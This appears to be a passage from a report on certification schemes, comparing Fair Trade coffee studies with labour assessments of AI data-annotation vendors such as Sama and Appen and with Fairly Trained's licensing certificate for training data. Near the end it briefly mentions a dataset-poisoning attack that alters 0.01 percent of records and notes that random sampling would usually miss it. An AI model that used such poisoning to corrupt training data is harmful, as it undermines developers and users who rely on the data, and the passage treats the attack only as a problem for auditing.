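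Simply comparing certified and uncertified mills could mislead, because mills choose whether to apply. Managers of four certified cooperatives typically said producers turned to Fair Trade when they had trouble selling their coffee. If so, certified mills might get low prices even if certification helped them.

To get around this, Dragusanu and colleagues looked at how the difference between certified and uncertified mills changed with the market price. They estimated an equation of the form

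mill's price = mill effect + year effect + *a* × certified + *b* × certified × gap.

The gap is the floor plus the fixed premium, minus the market price, and is set to zero in years when the market price is above the floor. The mill effect removes lasting differences between mills, and the year effect removes changes that affect all of them. The number of interest is *b*, the extra amount a certified mill receives for each additional cent of the gap.

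Suppose certified mills get 3 cents a pound less than other mills in a year when the gap is zero, perhaps because they have weaker connections with buyers, and 4 cents more in a year when the gap is 60 cents. Their price relative to other mills rose by 7 cents as the gap widened, so *b* is 7/60, or about 0.12. A lasting weakness cancels out because it is present in both years, whereas comparing the two groups in the second year alone would suggest that certification is worth only 4 cents. The method would still go wrong if certified mills coped better with low prices for some reason other than certification. Dragusanu and colleagues partly checked for this by allowing mills that initially exported more to respond differently, and the results barely changed.

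The estimate of *b* for exports was 0.11. It would have been about 1 if mills had sold all their certified coffee on Fair Trade terms, so Dragusanu and colleagues infer that the mills sold about 11 percent of it that way, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 24 percent. A simpler comparison gives a firmer result. In years when the market price was below the floor, certified mills' export prices rose by about 7.5 cents a pound relative to other mills'.

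The 11 percent may also underestimate the average share. Suppose a mill sells 25 percent of its coffee as Fair Trade when the gap is 20 cents, gaining an average of 5 cents a pound, and 15 percent when the gap is 60 cents, gaining 9 cents. Its gain rises by only 4 cents when the gap widens by 40 cents, so *b* is 0.10 even though the share never falls below 15 percent. The four cooperatives that the researchers interviewed in 2012 had sold 80, 53, 40 and 10 percent of their coffee as Fair Trade the year before.

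Certification also lowered a mill's yearly chance of closing by about 5 percentage points, in a sample where about 5 percent of mills closed each year. The Central American study could not have detected this benefit because it followed a single association.

To find out who gained, Dragusanu and colleagues linked the mills to household surveys from 2001 to 2009. The surveys did not record which mill a farmer used, but mills must process coffee within about a day of picking, so farms and mills are nearly always in the same canton, a local district. The researchers estimated how incomes changed with the share of a canton's coffee exports that came from certified mills. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no certified exports to the average share, about 9 percent.

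| Group | Share of coffee workforce | Average yearly income | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | $2,432 | +2.2% |
| Unskilled workers, such as pickers | 61% | $1,592 | No measurable effect |
| Intermediaries and their employees | 6% | $4,047 | −2.6% |

About a tenth of the owners' gain came at the expense of intermediaries, who lost business as cooperatives took over processing and selling. Fair Trade intends some of this shift, which narrowed the gap between intermediaries and farmers. But pickers, the largest and poorest group, gained nothing measurable. The cooperatives' members are mostly farm owners, and they are not obliged to spend the premium on higher wages for the people they hire. Dragusanu and colleagues also found no improvement in school enrolment, although cooperatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships.

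The estimate for owners is imprecise and looks large. It would imply that owners' incomes rise by about a quarter in a canton where all exports come from certified mills, but selling 11 percent of the crop for an extra 60 cents a pound would raise the average export price in those years by only about 6 percent. A farmer's profit can rise by a bigger percentage than the price because most costs stay the same, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

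### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that producers sold only a small part of their certified coffee on certified terms and benefited mainly when market prices were low. Their conclusions differ on whether certification was worth its cost.

| | De Janvry and colleagues | Dragusanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Individual sales by one association | Average prices at all mills, plus household incomes |
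| Share sold as Fair Trade | About 20%, observed | About 11%, inferred |
| Cost of certification | 3 cents a pound | $2 per farmer a year |
| Net benefit | Close to zero, and negative in 2005–09 | Positive for farm owners |

Much of the disagreement comes from the cost of certification. At 3 cents a pound, the median Guatemalan grower's share would be about $63 a year, roughly thirty times the Costa Rican figure. Large cooperatives pay lower fees per pound, which may explain part of the difference. If the association's cooperatives had paid only $2 per grower, they would have gained an average of about 1.6 cents a pound in 2005–09 instead of losing 1.3 cents.

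At such a low cost, free entry should have pushed the share of certified coffee sold as Fair Trade down to about 1 percent. Fees are probably not the only obstacle. Several Costa Rican cooperatives told the researchers that certification would stop them from selling profitable pesticides in their farm shops, and others needed skilled managers to meet the requirements. These obstacles limit entry, so certified mills can keep some of the gain.

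Neither study traced the money back to shoppers, so neither shows what share of the extra price paid in a supermarket reached a grower. They also did not measure slower benefits, such as access to credit or lasting relationships with buyers. More recent figures suggest that excess certification has eased but remains common. In 2023, cooperatives sold an average of 35 percent of their coffee on Fair Trade terms, according to Fairtrade International. The *Global Market Report* from IISD, a sustainability research institute, puts the share across all coffee certificates at about 51 percent.

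### A buyer that set the farmer's price

*Quality Upgrading in Global Supply Chains* (Macchiavello, Miquel-Florensa and colleagues, 2025) describes a Colombian programme that passed much more of its premium on to farmers. The programme rewarded better beans, not fairness, and was run by a large international buyer rather than an independent certifier.

In ordinary trade, Colombian farmers earned nothing extra for growing the top export grade, Supremo. The records of one large exporter show that it received 4.5 percent more for Supremo than for standard beans but paid its suppliers the same for both. Growing Supremo takes years of investment in replanting and pruning. The exporter can refuse to pay extra once the beans reach the mill, and farmers who expect this have no reason to invest.

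The buyer solved the problem by setting both the price it paid a second exporter and the price that exporter had to pay farmers. From 2008 the programme expanded across two southern regions, offering training, seedlings and a premium of about 10 percent for farmers who met its standards for growing practices and bean quality. Posters at the buying points showed farmers the premium they should receive. The buyer also promised to take all qualifying coffee. It paid the exporter 13 to 14 percent above the usual export price for Supremo to make the arrangement worthwhile.

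Farmers did receive the premium. Records from one of the cooperatives that bought the coffee show that it paid 9 to 11 percent more for programme coffee, even between sales by the same farmer in the same season. In 2018–19 the programme took an average of 97 percent of what participating farmers sold to that cooperative, so excess certification was a minor problem. The premium of 600 pesos a kilogram was about twice the extra cost of picking and processing Supremo, though farmers had to pay for their earlier investments out of the difference.

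Macchiavello and colleagues estimate that the programme raised the total gains from the coffee trade in these regions by 8 to 18 percent, and that farmers received 36 to 62 percent of the increase. These estimates come from a model fitted to the data, so they are less certain than the recorded prices. An earlier paper on the programme, *Buyer-Driven Upgrading in GVCs*, estimated the increase in total gains at 30 percent. Training and seedlings account for some of the farmers' gain, but the researchers attribute at least a third of it to the buyer's control over the farmer's price. Farmers with larger and better farms were the most likely to take part.

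### How well the comparison with AI inputs holds

Coffee has many small growers, and no single Fair Trade buyer has to find a use for all the certified coffee. Data work also has many workers and vendors, but a few developers buy much of the output, which makes it closer to the Colombian programme than to Fair Trade. A developer could set both the vendor's price and the annotator's wage, and tell annotators what they should be earning. It could just as easily end the arrangement, and workers would then lose the extra pay. Compute, unlike coffee, has a few large sellers, which hardly need a price floor.

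An annotator employed by a vendor is in much the same position as a coffee picker, because someone else receives the premium. The Costa Rican evidence therefore gives little reason to expect annotators to gain from a premium paid to their employer. It does not show that a certificate requiring higher wages would fail, because the Fair Trade standard for hired workers requires little more than the local minimum wage.

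Small farms in the Central American highlands grow fairly similar coffee. De Janvry and colleagues estimate that differences in quality changed the price gap between the association's Fair Trade and ordinary coffee by less than 1.6 cents a pound, so a premium is easy to see. It would be much harder to see in data work, where one contract might involve drawing boxes around cars and the next checking medical advice. Neither task has a public benchmark price, so an offsetting cut in base pay would also be hard to spot. An auditor could look for such a cut by comparing what the same annotators earn for the same task on certified and uncertified contracts, much as the researchers did with split deliveries of coffee.

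Training data vary even more. A floor price per word or per image would be too high for some material and too low to affect the rest. But variety also gives sellers some protection against free entry, because a newly certified collection of news articles cannot replace a set of expert-written physics problems the way one certified coffee farm can replace another. Owners of unusual datasets might therefore keep a premium that owners of ordinary web text would lose to competition. Rented chips of the same model are probably the most uniform of the three inputs, although the security of their data centres varies.

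A developer's purchasing department can commit to far more certified work in one contract than thousands of coffee shoppers could, but it needs a business reason. The Colombian buyer paid a premium because it wanted a reliable supply of better beans, which farmers would not grow without the extra money. A developer has a similar reason to pay for careful labels or clean provenance, and to make sure the money reaches whoever does the extra work. It does not have that reason to pay for better working conditions when they have no effect on the data.

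## Assessments of companies that supply data work

Researchers have far fewer records of data work than of coffee. Companies that supply data work rarely publish what clients pay them or what they pay workers on each contract. Outsiders rely on workers, journalists, court cases and a handful of assessments by Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin Social Science Centre. Fairwork scores these suppliers on how they treat workers. It also offers a certificate to lead firms, under different rules about payment and secrecy.

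### How Fairwork scores a vendor

Fairwork (2025) explains its scoring in a report on Sama, an annotation company with offices in Kenya and Uganda. A vendor can earn up to two points under each of five principles.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the local minimum wage for all hours worked, on time | At least a local living wage |
| Conditions | Limits on hours; protection from strain and traumatic content | Paid leave, and help with healthcare where the state doesn't provide it |
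| Contracts | A clear contract that can last as long as the project | A permanent post on request after three years; severance pay |
| Management | No bullying or retaliation; a right to appeal against dismissal | Limited surveillance; appeals against automated decisions |
| Representation | Freedom to organise, and a written offer to bargain | A recognised union or works council, or a real role in running the company |

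The second point depends on the first, so a company that pays a living wage but leaves some overtime unpaid scores nothing for pay.

Researchers gather public information, ask managers for contracts and policies, and interview workers in confidence for about an hour each. External reviewers then score an anonymised summary of the evidence and agree on a provisional score with the researchers. The vendor sees that score and suggested changes, and can send more evidence or rewrite its policies before the score becomes final.

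A vendor may miss a point because it broke the standard, or only because Fairwork couldn't confirm that it complied. A vendor may also earn a point for a policy that is only a few weeks old.

The German development ministry funds the project, and Fairwork took no money from Sama for the assessment. That avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor.

### A certificate for the lead firm

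The AI Supply Chain Certification is for companies that buy data work. Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* divides it into four phases:

1. **Discovery and risk assessment.** Fairwork maps the lead firm's suppliers, reviews their contracts and interviews workers.
2. **Action planning.** The lead firm and Fairwork agree on what to fix and in what order.
3. **Implementation and training.** The lead firm and its suppliers carry out the plan, and Fairwork trains purchasing staff.
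4. **Monitoring and reporting.** Fairwork returns after 12 to 24 months, speaks to workers again and checks contracts, wages and conditions.

A lead firm can stop after the second phase and keep the results as a private audit. If it commits to the full process, it first receives an "Onboard" badge, then an "Endorsed" badge after a successful follow-up. Fairwork's guide is inconsistent about whether the "Onboard" badge comes before or after action planning, but in both cases the firm receives it before having to fix anything. A developer could discover that a vendor pays less than the minimum wage, agree on a plan, and display the badge while wages stay the same. Fairwork can suspend or revoke the badge if the developer later fails the follow-up.

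The lead firm pays for the certificate and holds it. Fairwork quotes the firm a price privately, based on the number and location of its suppliers. It keeps the audit report confidential unless the firm chooses to publish it. The Onboard badge verifies that a firm has examined its supply chain, and the Endorsed badge verifies that it has taken measurable steps to improve conditions. The scheme sets no premium, so workers receive more money only if the plan leads to higher wages.

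Fairwork does not name any holder of either badge in its guides to the scheme or its reports on Sama, Appen and Tinkogroup. Those three vendors went through assessments, which do not lead to a certificate.

### Sama's scores

Sama had its headquarters in San Francisco and employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Its clients included Meta, Microsoft and Walmart. It advertised itself as an ethical employer and was a certified B Corporation. The non-profit B Lab gives this status to whole companies for their social and environmental performance. A certified company pays B Lab's fee and holds the certificate, and its customers pay no set premium.

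In 2023 Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African offices, which initially scored 0 out of 10. Sama then made or committed to 24 changes, which raised the score to 5. A follow-up that ended in October 2025 lowered it to 3, with one point each for pay, conditions and contracts. B Lab's directory still listed Sama as certified in August 2025, so a B Corp certificate is poor evidence that a vendor meets Fairwork's labour standards.

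The drop from 5 to 3 doesn't show that conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave points partly for promises, but in 2025 it wanted evidence that Sama had kept them, and it could not confirm seven of the 24. For example, Sama had promised to make one-year contracts the default but had not. But it had stopped using screen-monitoring software and aligned contract lengths with project lengths.

Fairwork was also somewhat lenient in 2025. Sama workers said that time spent correcting tasks, in meetings and in compulsory wellness sessions could go unpaid. Sama changed its overtime policy to include this time and told its staff, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as enough for the minimum-wage point.

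The living-wage point was harder to settle. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3 percent, to 30,805 shillings ($238). In Uganda it raised its lowest salary by 4.7 percent in Kampala, to $266, and by 3.8 percent in Gulu, to $247. Sama said it used the Anker method, a common way to calculate a living wage, but Fairwork objected that Sama had left workers' dependants out of the food costs.

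This omission can make a large difference. The Anker method adds up what a typical family needs and divides the total by the number of full-time wages the family is likely to have. If food costs $40 a month per person and a family of four has the equivalent of 1.6 wages, each wage has to cover $100 of food. If the calculation includes only the worker's own meals, the figure is $40, and the "living wage" is lower by $60, a quarter of Sama's minimum salary in Kenya.

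Sama agreed to the follow-up but refused to let Fairwork visit its offices or survey all its staff. Fairwork instead found workers through unions, researchers and a public call on social media, and interviewed 32 of them, about 1 percent of the workforce. People with grievances may be more likely to answer such a call, so the interviews can't show how common the problems were, which a survey of all staff could have done.

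Several workers described "benching", or waiting without pay between contracts, and said that fear of it kept them quiet. Sama had introduced a policy on freedom of association, but one worker said that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice".

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites continuing lawsuits and worker protests as evidence that Sama's problems persisted despite its work with Fairwork. The 2025 interviews are better evidence of this than the lawsuits. The lawsuits are weak evidence because they mainly concern content moderation, which Sama gave up in March 2023, before Fairwork's first assessment.

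### After Meta ended its contract

On 16 April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi because Meta was ending a large contract. Annotators there had labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Two months earlier, a Swedish newspaper had published an investigation into the glasses. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) describes recordings of bathroom visits, bank cards and pornography that workers had to watch.

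According to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026), Sama described the loss of the contract as part of the normal turnover of client projects and said it had tried to save the jobs in talks with Meta. In its statement, reported in Nairobi Leo's *Nairobi-Based Company Announces Redundancies Affecting Over 1,000 Employees*, Sama also repeated that staff received "living wages and full benefits". Fairwork had declined to give Sama the living-wage point six months earlier.

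A former worker, called Grace in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, gave Arends (2026) a different account. Grace said that staff had heard the newspaper investigation was the reason, and that Meta had emptied their work queues around midnight on the day the investigation was published. According to Arends, Meta's position was that Sama was the employer. HapaKenya reports speculation that Meta wanted to distance itself from a privacy investigation by Kenya's data protection regulator, but offers no direct evidence of Meta's motive.

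Grace had worked at Sama for more than ten years and earned about 30,000 shillings a month before tax, roughly the company's minimum.

In November, Sama told creditors that it was closing and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). A case brought by 184 former Facebook moderators against Sama, Meta and others was before a Nairobi court that October (Radio Generation, 2026, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*). Kenya's parliament had meanwhile approved changes to a business bill that would make outsourcing companies responsible for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the changes in effect free Meta and other clients from legal responsibility.

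There is no evidence that the Fairwork score caused either the loss of the contract or the liquidation. But most of Sama's promises no longer help its workers, including new safeguards to stop managers from penalising workers for complaints when their contracts came up for renewal.

### Appen and Tinkogroup

Appen cooperated more fully than Sama. Fairwork (2025) visited Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, and surveyed and interviewed staff, who label images and moderate explicit content. Appen scored 4 out of 10. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, a much smaller company based in Estonia that hires freelancers, mostly in Ukraine. Fairwork has also assessed Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian annotation company.

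| | Sama, 2025 | Appen, 2025 | Tinkogroup, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce covered | About 3,300 in Kenya and Uganda | About 1,400 at one office | About 55 contractors |
| Evidence from workers | 32 interviews | 129 survey responses, 14 interviews | 23 survey responses, 8 interviews |
| Published score | 3 | 4 | None |
| Monthly pay | From $238 in Kenya | $278 | About $387 on average |
| Pays the minimum wage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
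| Pays a living wage | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |
| Changes or commitments | 22 | 15 | 15 |

Basic pay at Appen's office was about 15 percent above the regional minimum wage. Even so, 57 percent of survey respondents worried about covering their living costs always or most of the time. Appen, like Sama, disagreed with Fairwork about how many people one wage should support. It argued that the living-wage estimate by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, should apply to a family's combined income, although IBON advised applying it to each worker.

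The one-point difference between Appen and Sama is too small to rank them by. Fairwork gave Appen both points for management, partly because workers generally thought its policies were effective. Yet one annotator there had seen people lose their jobs after complaining, and Fairwork counted similar fears against Sama. Appen's managers also emailed the survey invitation to all staff, while Fairwork reached Sama's workers through unions and social media. These methods could give quite different impressions of similar workplaces.

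The score also covers only a small part of Appen, which says it has more than a million freelancers worldwide. A client that hires those freelancers can learn little about their pay from an assessment of salaried staff in Imus.

Fairwork chose not to publish a score for Tinkogroup. In the same report, Fairwork says that it publishes scores to create accountability, but that a final report does not have to disclose a score.

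### Changes on paper and changes in practice

Most of Tinkogroup's 15 changes were to written documents. The assessment began in December 2025 and ended in February 2026, which left almost no time to see whether the new policies worked. Some of the policies were also weak as written. Tinkogroup had a clause that let it dismiss people "for any reason", which it removed from one document but kept in another. It also gave long-serving contractors the right to request a review of their employment status, but it could refuse any request and withdraw the policy at any time.

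Other rules were useful if managers followed them. Tinkogroup's contractors gained a written right to refuse distressing tasks, though they could already ask informally for different work. They had told researchers that managers were generally supportive, so a new ban on bullying may have just put the company's existing practice in writing.

At Appen, workers' accounts sometimes contradicted the company's rules. Managers said that staff had 30 minutes of paid breaks a day. On some projects, however, annotators had to log eight hours of "tool time", and the clock stopped after two minutes without activity. One annotator told Fairwork that colleagues clicked one another's mice to keep the clock running during toilet breaks. Content moderators gained ten extra days of paid leave a year and access to counselling, and one worker interviewed confirmed that the company provided support.

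Tinkogroup's contractors said that they were paid on time and in full. Workers at Sama reported much more mixed results. Sama also failed to carry out commitments it had made, which shows why counting promises is a poor way to measure progress.

None of these assessments compared vendors with similar ones that Fairwork did not assess. They can show that a policy exists, or that workers are unaware of a change the vendor claims to have made, but not that Fairwork caused an improvement. Sama might have raised its minimum salary in Kenya by 2.3 percent anyway, to keep up with the cost of living. Vendors that agree to an assessment may already have been planning reforms.

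Even the two assessments of Sama are hard to compare, because Fairwork changed how it treated promises after the first one. Fairwork could run a better test by recruiting 20 willing vendors, assessing ten chosen at random in the first year, and surveying workers at all 20 before and after that year. It could assess the other ten afterwards, so none would miss out. Payroll records would show whether new overtime policies had changed anyone's pay. With 20 vendors, the trial could detect only large effects.

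### What clients pay and what workers receive

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 study by Silva for the Dutch research centre SOMO, identifies from public sources at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The real number is probably higher, because the big technology companies often keep these relationships secret. Amazon appears to use 18 of the 30. A single client can account for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the client usually has several other vendors.

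Contract prices are mostly secret too. Without them, nobody can calculate how much of a client's payment reaches workers.

After a pay dispute, US workers at Appen who trained Google's AI model won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in roughly 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 jobs. Google said that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason, but other vendors could reasonably take the loss of the contract as a warning against raising wages.

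Clients also leave for reasons unrelated to wages. After Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to protect its business information. Google had paid Scale about $150 million a year, a fifth of Scale's revenue. A month later, Scale announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. In its reply to Silva, Scale said there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected contributors' earnings or opportunities.

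The table compares pay before tax. The first two rows are based on a 40-hour week, and the third on the 30 to 40 hours that Tinkogroup's contractors typically work.

| Workers | Approximate pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Sama, Kenya, lowest salary in 2025 | $1.38 |
| Appen, Philippines, fixed salary in 2025 | $1.60 |
| Tinkogroup, average in 2026 | $2.23 to $2.98 |
| 15 online platforms, average | $2.15 |
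| Appen, US workers on Google's AI after the rise | $14.50 |

The platform average of $2.15 an hour comes from a Fairwork survey of 752 workers in 94 countries, as reported by the trade publication Outsource Accelerator. Workers spent 26.8 percent of their time on unpaid activities, such as looking for tasks and taking tests. If the average covers those hours too, workers earned about $2.94 for each hour on a paid task, and an auditor who looked only at paid tasks would overstate their hourly earnings by more than a third. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the American union CWA, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the complaints of US data workers, so unpaid time is also a problem where hourly rates are higher.

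Specialists can also earn much less than the advertised rate. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes doctoral graduates, lawyers and bankers who train models through platforms such as Mercor. One communications expert joined a project for a leading AI lab, which soon cut the time allowed for each task, and pay was withheld for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, which increased competition for tasks. If a specialist takes 45 minutes per task at an advertised $60 an hour, and the client cuts the limit to 30 minutes and rejects slower work, the specialist earns nothing unless they work faster, even though the advertised rate hasn't changed. A certificate for expert work would need to check time limits and rejected tasks as well as rates.

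Neither the Fairwork assessments nor Silva's study reports a buyer paying more because a vendor had scored well. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends data work vendors after checking their cybersecurity and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that it checks working conditions.

The big technology companies have voluntary standards. Amazon says its supply chain standards require every supplier to provide safe conditions and treat workers with respect. Google has guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work. Microsoft assessed human rights risks in its AI supply chain and found low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. These are company policies rather than certificates, and each company pays for and applies its own. Vendors receive no set premium for complying. The companies publish too little about their vendors for outsiders to judge the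 results.

Money is probably less of an obstacle for a large client than for a vendor. If each of Sama's 3,000 workers in Kenya had needed another $60 a month to reach a living wage, the raises would have cost about $2.2 million a year. Meta could easily have afforded that, but Sama would have had to fund it from contracts that its clients could cancel.

### Does engagement help workers or protect lead firms?

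The best argument for working with vendors is that it can bring specific improvements. If an annotator with an eight-hour day also does half an hour of unpaid corrections and meetings, paying for that time raises daily pay by about 6 percent, more than twice Sama's last increase in its Kenyan minimum salary. Appen stopped monitoring remote workers with Time Doctor, a tracking program, and set up a monthly forum with elected leaders, held during paid hours. Sama stopped requiring new mothers to work night shifts in the first five months after returning from leave. Reforms like these can help people now, while a law or a union agreement might take years.

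Critics argue that clients have the most power over working conditions but can avoid responsibility for them. Appen's workers go without pay when a client has no tasks for them, a practice the company calls mandatory time off. One of them told Fairwork that managers answered complaints about workload with, "The client is the client; they pay us." None of the three vendors in the table earned the point for secure employment, and permanent jobs are expensive for vendors to offer because clients can stop sending work at short notice.

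Bad publicity about a contractor doesn't necessarily help its workers if the client can give the work to another one. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) describes how the outsourcing company Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, partly because of negative coverage of its Arizona office and partly because Meta controlled the work so tightly. Cognizant moved most of its moderators in Hyderabad to another large subcontractor. According to Ahmad, such transfers rarely improve conditions, because the new employer usually keeps the same surveillance and low pay.

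Audits could make it even easier for lead firms to avoid blame. A developer with an Onboard badge could cite its audit when journalists ask about a vendor, while the findings stay confidential. Fairwork publishes its ratings, but Scale AI told Silva that Fairwork's evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas". Publishing the evidence behind a rating would help outsiders judge both objections, as long as it does not identify workers.

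Fairwork accepts much of this criticism. It says that transparency alone won't correct the imbalance between clients and suppliers, and it created the certificate to bring lead firms' contracts and purchasing into the process. Those are the right things to target, because a vendor cannot guarantee wages or job security that its clients won't pay for. But the certification steps Fairwork has published include no minimum price for suppliers and no notice period for ending a contract, so they don't clearly stop a certified developer from dropping a vendor overnight and keeping its certificate.

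## Contracts and certificates for training data

The best-known certificate for training data covers permission to use the data, but not how much people were paid to produce it. The non-profit Fairly Trained launched the certificate in early 2024. Its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned from Stability AI, which makes an image generator, because the company used copyrighted work without consent.

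### Fairly Trained's certificate

Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, everything a certified model trains on must belong to one of four groups:

- data that a rights holder has supplied for training under a contract
- data under an open licence that suits the intended use
- data in the public domain worldwide
- data that the developer fully owns

The same rules apply to any outside model in the product and to any model that produced synthetic training data, so a developer can't get round them by training on the answers of a chatbot that learned from scraped books. Fairly Trained also excludes models that rely on fair use, the exception in US copyright law that many AI companies cite.

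An applicant fills in a short online form and then sends a written submission. The submission has to show that the applicant checks whether its data suppliers hold the necessary rights and records which data went into each model. Fairly Trained reviews the submission, sometimes asks for more information, and reassesses certificate holders every year. Newton-Rex said in an early 2024 interview with Scientific American, *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, that much of this depended on trust and that Fairly Trained did not examine companies' systems.

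Newton-Rex thought a questionnaire was enough because companies that train without licences were "pretty open about it". That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. *Guilt-free AI?* (McEvoy, 2026) describes music AI companies filling their press releases with talk of ethics and transparency, including Suno, which had admitted training the early models for its song generator on music scraped without permission. Once a clean reputation attracts customers, more companies have a reason to exaggerate, and a questionnaire is a weak way to catch them.

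The developer pays for the certificate and holds it. The fees depend on its revenue.

| Developer's annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 |
| $500,000 to $5 million | $250 | $2,000 |
| $5 million to $10 million | $350 | $4,000 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 |

These fees would not deter a large developer, though giving up unlicensed data would cost it a lot. The low fees also limit how much checking Fairly Trained can do. If a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour, the largest applicants' first-year fees pay for about 43 hours and the smallest applicants' for about four. Applicants pay the annual fee only if they pass, so Fairly Trained receives $500 from a large developer that it rejects and $6,500 from one that it approves. A non-profit may resist the temptation to approve applicants for the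 extra money, but regulators wanted to remove this kind of incentive from rating agencies by making fees flat and payable up front.

The standard sets no price premium. If customers pay more for a certified product, the developer keeps the extra money unless its licences entitle creators to a share. A licence from a record label or stock image library counts as consent, so the developer doesn't have to contact the musicians or photographers. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild, quoted in Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*, called the certificate an important step towards consent and compensation for authors. The rules require consent but not compensation, and a developer that trained a certified model entirely on public-domain books would pay no authors.

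### Who holds it, and what they gain

In December 2025, Fairly Trained listed 13 certificate holders. Eleven make music or other audio, Voicemod alters voices, and KL3M is a language model for businesses. No leading general-purpose model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or any other company was on the list. Bria, an image-generation company and one of the nine holders at launch, was no longer listed.

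Newton-Rex said he had started with small companies because they move faster. He also said that many of the largest companies could not meet the standard, and at the time he knew of no large language model that could. KL3M has since met the standard, though it does not compete with the leading chatbots.

A developer can also have only part of a product certified. An image generator, for instance, may use one model to interpret the user's words and another to produce the picture. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* introduced a separate badge for partly certified products and required holders to tell users which parts lack a certificate. The music generator Jen has this badge for its audio models, and Kits AI has it for its voice and instrument models. A customer who sees only the badge could easily assume that it covers the whole product.

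Neither the list of certificate holders nor Fairly Trained's announcements mention anyone charging more or winning customers because of the certificate. Holloway, news editor at an association for self-published authors, doubted in 2024 that AI customers would pay a premium for it.

Licensing may instead benefit AI developers by giving music made with their tools access to the market. In April 2026, the music distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore began automatically blocking tracks made on unlicensed AI platforms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Tech startup RTM Audio launches AI music detector UAI*. Musicians who want to release songs through them therefore have a reason to avoid unlicensed generators, even cheaper ones. In July, Universal, Sony, Warner and other music companies proposed keeping songs from unauthorised AI services out of the official charts (Music Business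 Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*). These companies own music that AI developers need to license, so they would profit from a rule that made licences more necessary. Neither measure requires Fairly Trained's certificate.

Data sellers can also get certificates, but these tend to cover the company, not the dataset. In *Defined.ai Awarded ISO 42001 Certification*, Defined.ai (2026), which sells training data, announced that it had met an international standard for managing AI systems. The audit covers how the company manages risks, responsibilities and improvements. Defined.ai also describes all its data as consented and fully vetted for provenance, but a management certificate does not confirm that for any particular recording or image. Companies normally pay for ISO audits themselves, and the standard does not entitle them or their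 data contributors to a premium.

### Judging data without handing them over

Sellers can show buyers only a sample of a dataset, which reduces the risk that a buyer copies the data during an inspection. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records and an independent certifier picks 1,000 at random for the buyer. If 5 percent of the sample have wrong labels, the error rate in the full dataset is very likely between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The buyer learns a good deal about quality from only 1 percent of the data. The certifier has to choose the sample because a seller would be tempted to pick its best records.

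Sampling is much worse at finding sabotage. Chan and colleagues discussed an attack that altered 0.01 percent of a dataset, which here would be ten records. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all ten about 90 percent of the time.

A sample also can't fully show what a dataset is worth to a particular buyer because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, that depends on what the buyer already has. A developer with a million chess games gains little from another 100,000, however accurate they are. One answer is to let the developer run its own tests on a computer that the seller or certifier controls, and take away only the results.

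Legal status is harder to check because nothing in a file reliably reveals it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this legal opacity, and say doubts can remain even after an investigation. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes in a post collected under Techdirt's *ai training* that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Owners can also register some works, such as private software code, without making a sample public. The foundation is campaigning against a bill that would make developers disclose the registered works they use, but the gaps in the records also affect developers who want to obey the law.

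Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare data with grain, which became easier to trade once buyers and sellers had common grades. The comparison works fairly well for quality but less well for rights. An inspector can grade wheat by looking at it, but checking the rights to a song requires knowing who wrote it, who recorded it, and what each of them signed.

A contract can protect the buyer where inspection fails. The seller can promise that it has the necessary rights and agree to cover the buyer's losses if it doesn't. This gives the seller a reason to check its own suppliers, but the promise offers little protection if the seller is a small company and the claim against the buyer is large.

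### What records and tests can establish

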